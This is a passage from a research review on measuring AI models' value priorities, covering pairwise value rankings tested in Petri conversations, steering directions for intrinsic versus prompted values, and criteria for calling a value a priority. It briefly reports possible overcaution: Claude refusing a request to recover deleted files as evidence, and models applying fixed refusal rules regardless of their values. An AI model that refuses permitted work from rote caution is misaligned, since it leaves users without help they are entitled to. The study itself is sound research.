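For GPT-4.1-mini, "dramatic craft" had a strength of 1.71 and "narrative restraint" −0.02. The difference of 1.73 gives dramatic craft an 85% chance of winning. For Grok-4, the difference was 7.10, so a win is almost certain. Tim's version also included a term for questions whose wording favoured one of the values.

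The rankings predicted results that had not been used to build them, but much better for some models than for others. Accuracy was 88.1% for Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62.6% for OpenAI's o3 and 62.4% for o4-mini. Guessing would give 50%. Low accuracy could mean that a model has no stable ranking, or that it usually finds an answer that serves both values, which leaves no clear winner.

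For the longer conversations, Tim used Petri, Anthropic's open-source testing tool, in which one AI model questions another over several turns and a grader scores the transcript. The test covered 20 pairs of values and four models, with four conversations per pair. Within each model, the value with the higher strength tended to score higher in conversation too. The predictions were weakest for GPT-4.1-mini, where the gaps in strength were smaller. The rankings also predicted differences between only some pairs of models.

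This was a favourable test because Tim chose models whose rankings were already fairly accurate and value pairs with large predicted differences. It shows that strong preferences can carry over to longer conversations, but provides little evidence about the small differences between values that are common in a published profile.

A win for a value in the grading also may not mean that the assistant prioritizes that value. In one example, a user asked how to recover deleted files as evidence against a suspected child abuser. Claude refused and recommended leaving the work to the authorities. The reply scored 2 for "legal justice" and 0 for "experience sharing", so it counted as a win for legal justice. But a general caution about requests for technical help would explain the refusal equally well.

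Tim also tried rewriting borderline requests to appeal to a model's highest-ranked values. If those values guided the decision to refuse, the models should have refused less often. Overall they did not, and only Grok-4 refused less, on just one set of questions, which could be chance. Tim suggests that training may give models something like fixed rules about refusals that override other values. A ranking from ordinary trade-offs would then fail to predict what a model does when such a rule applies.

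### Intrinsic and prompted values inside a model

Another approach is to look inside the model for what causes its replies to express a value. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* compares intrinsic values, which a model expresses without being told to, with prompted values, which it expresses because an instruction names them.

The researchers gave several open models 26,334 questions from real chatbot users, with and without an instruction to prioritise a value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies by whether they expressed that value. The researchers then averaged each model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers, over each group of replies. They subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in those numbers for each value, once for replies without the instruction (intrinsic expression) and once for replies with it (prompted expression).

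Adding such a direction to the model's activity made it express the value more. In the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the intrinsic directions raised scores on a six-point questionnaire by an average of 1.74 points, and the prompted ones by 2.21. After the researchers removed each direction's overlap with the other, the prompted ones still raised scores by 1.62 points, but the intrinsic ones by only 0.47.

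Intrinsic and prompted expression of values therefore share some mechanisms. The shared parts for the ten values formed clusters that matched Schwartz's four higher-order groups fairly well. The parts specific to intrinsic values produced more varied wording. For achievement, intrinsic replies often contained words like "work" and "project", while prompted replies repeated "achievement" and "goals". The parts specific to prompted values made the models follow instructions more readily, including those unrelated to values.

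A value label in a profile can reflect the model itself or the instructions it was given. If a company gives its assistant hidden instructions to respect tradition, the assistant's replies express tradition partly because it is following them. Researchers should remove such instructions to study the model, but keep them to describe the product.

The internal directions don't reveal how a model ranks values. The researchers found a direction for power as well as one for benevolence, because a model that can write about both must represent both. The directions' resemblance to Schwartz's circle could also come from learning how people write about values, whichever values the model tends to favour.

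### Do human values fit a model?

A more basic objection to all of these methods is that Schwartz derived his values from the needs of people with bodies, relationships and groups to maintain. A language model has no health to protect or old age to save for. It can recommend pleasure or safety to a user, but it's unclear what hedonism or personal security would mean as goals of its own. Han and colleagues add that models may have memorised the standard questionnaires during training, and that items written for people, such as "I am talkative", may not apply to models.

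Schwartz also defines a value as something that holds across situations, but the values models express often change with the situation. Zhang and colleagues could raise or lower almost every value by assigning the model a role. In the dilemmas of Chiu and colleagues, privacy ranked about six places higher when the dilemma affected humans than when it affected other AI systems. *Do LLMs Have Values?* reports that when GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 repeated a task of choosing emojis for tweets five times, they answered more than half of the questions inconsistently, even with little randomness in their settings. However, choosing an emoji is a weak test of values.

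The usual reply is that a profile only has to describe and predict behaviour. A bank's lending formula has no desires, but someone who studies enough of its decisions can work out how it weighs income against debt and predict the next one. *Do LLMs Have Values?* takes a similar view. It defines a model's values as the stable preferences reflected in its judgements across contexts, so a model can have values without having needs or feelings.

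This argument is convincing, but it changes what we can infer from a value label. Schwartz's theory predicts that a person who ranks security high will probably rank stimulation low, and decades of surveys support this. Researchers can't assume that the same holds for a model, so they have to test each such prediction on its replies. They also need to show that the profile predicts new replies better than the topic alone does.

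### When to call a value a priority

Researchers could give two assistants the same request from a user who wants to leave a steady job to open a bakery, varying only the user's savings, from one month to three years of living costs. If assistant A starts recommending the bakery at six months and assistant B at two years, B seems to give more weight to security relative to self-direction. Unlike a simple ranking of values, this design shows roughly how much security each assistant would give up for self-direction.

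However, the difference might come from a belief that bakeries fail more often rather than from B's priorities. Stating the chance of failure in the request would help to rule this out. Researchers should also vary other details, such as the user's age and the order of the options, to check that the assistant isn't responding to one of those.

Calling security a priority for B would require several kinds of evidence:

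- **Real conflicts.** Each option serves one of the two values at the expense of the other, and neither is always the more cautious choice or the one the user seems to want.
- **Stable choices.** B favours security across different wordings, repeated runs and several topics, without an assigned role.
- **Evidence from its own advice.** The pattern appears in what B recommends in ordinary replies, and not only when researchers ask which value matters more.
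- **Successful predictions.** The ranking predicts B's advice in new conflicts, including longer conversations, better than B's overall rate for each value does.
- **Checked labels.** People confirm a sample of the labels for each assistant, since a biased detector could create the difference.

None of the studies above meets all of these conditions. Chiu and colleagues and Tim come closest, because they use conflicts and test their rankings on something new. An ordinary frequency profile meets none of the first four, so it supports only the claim that an assistant "often expresses" security. If B passed every test, the results could support a stronger claim, such as "B puts financial security above independence in career advice". Extending that claim to medical or political questions would require testing those too.
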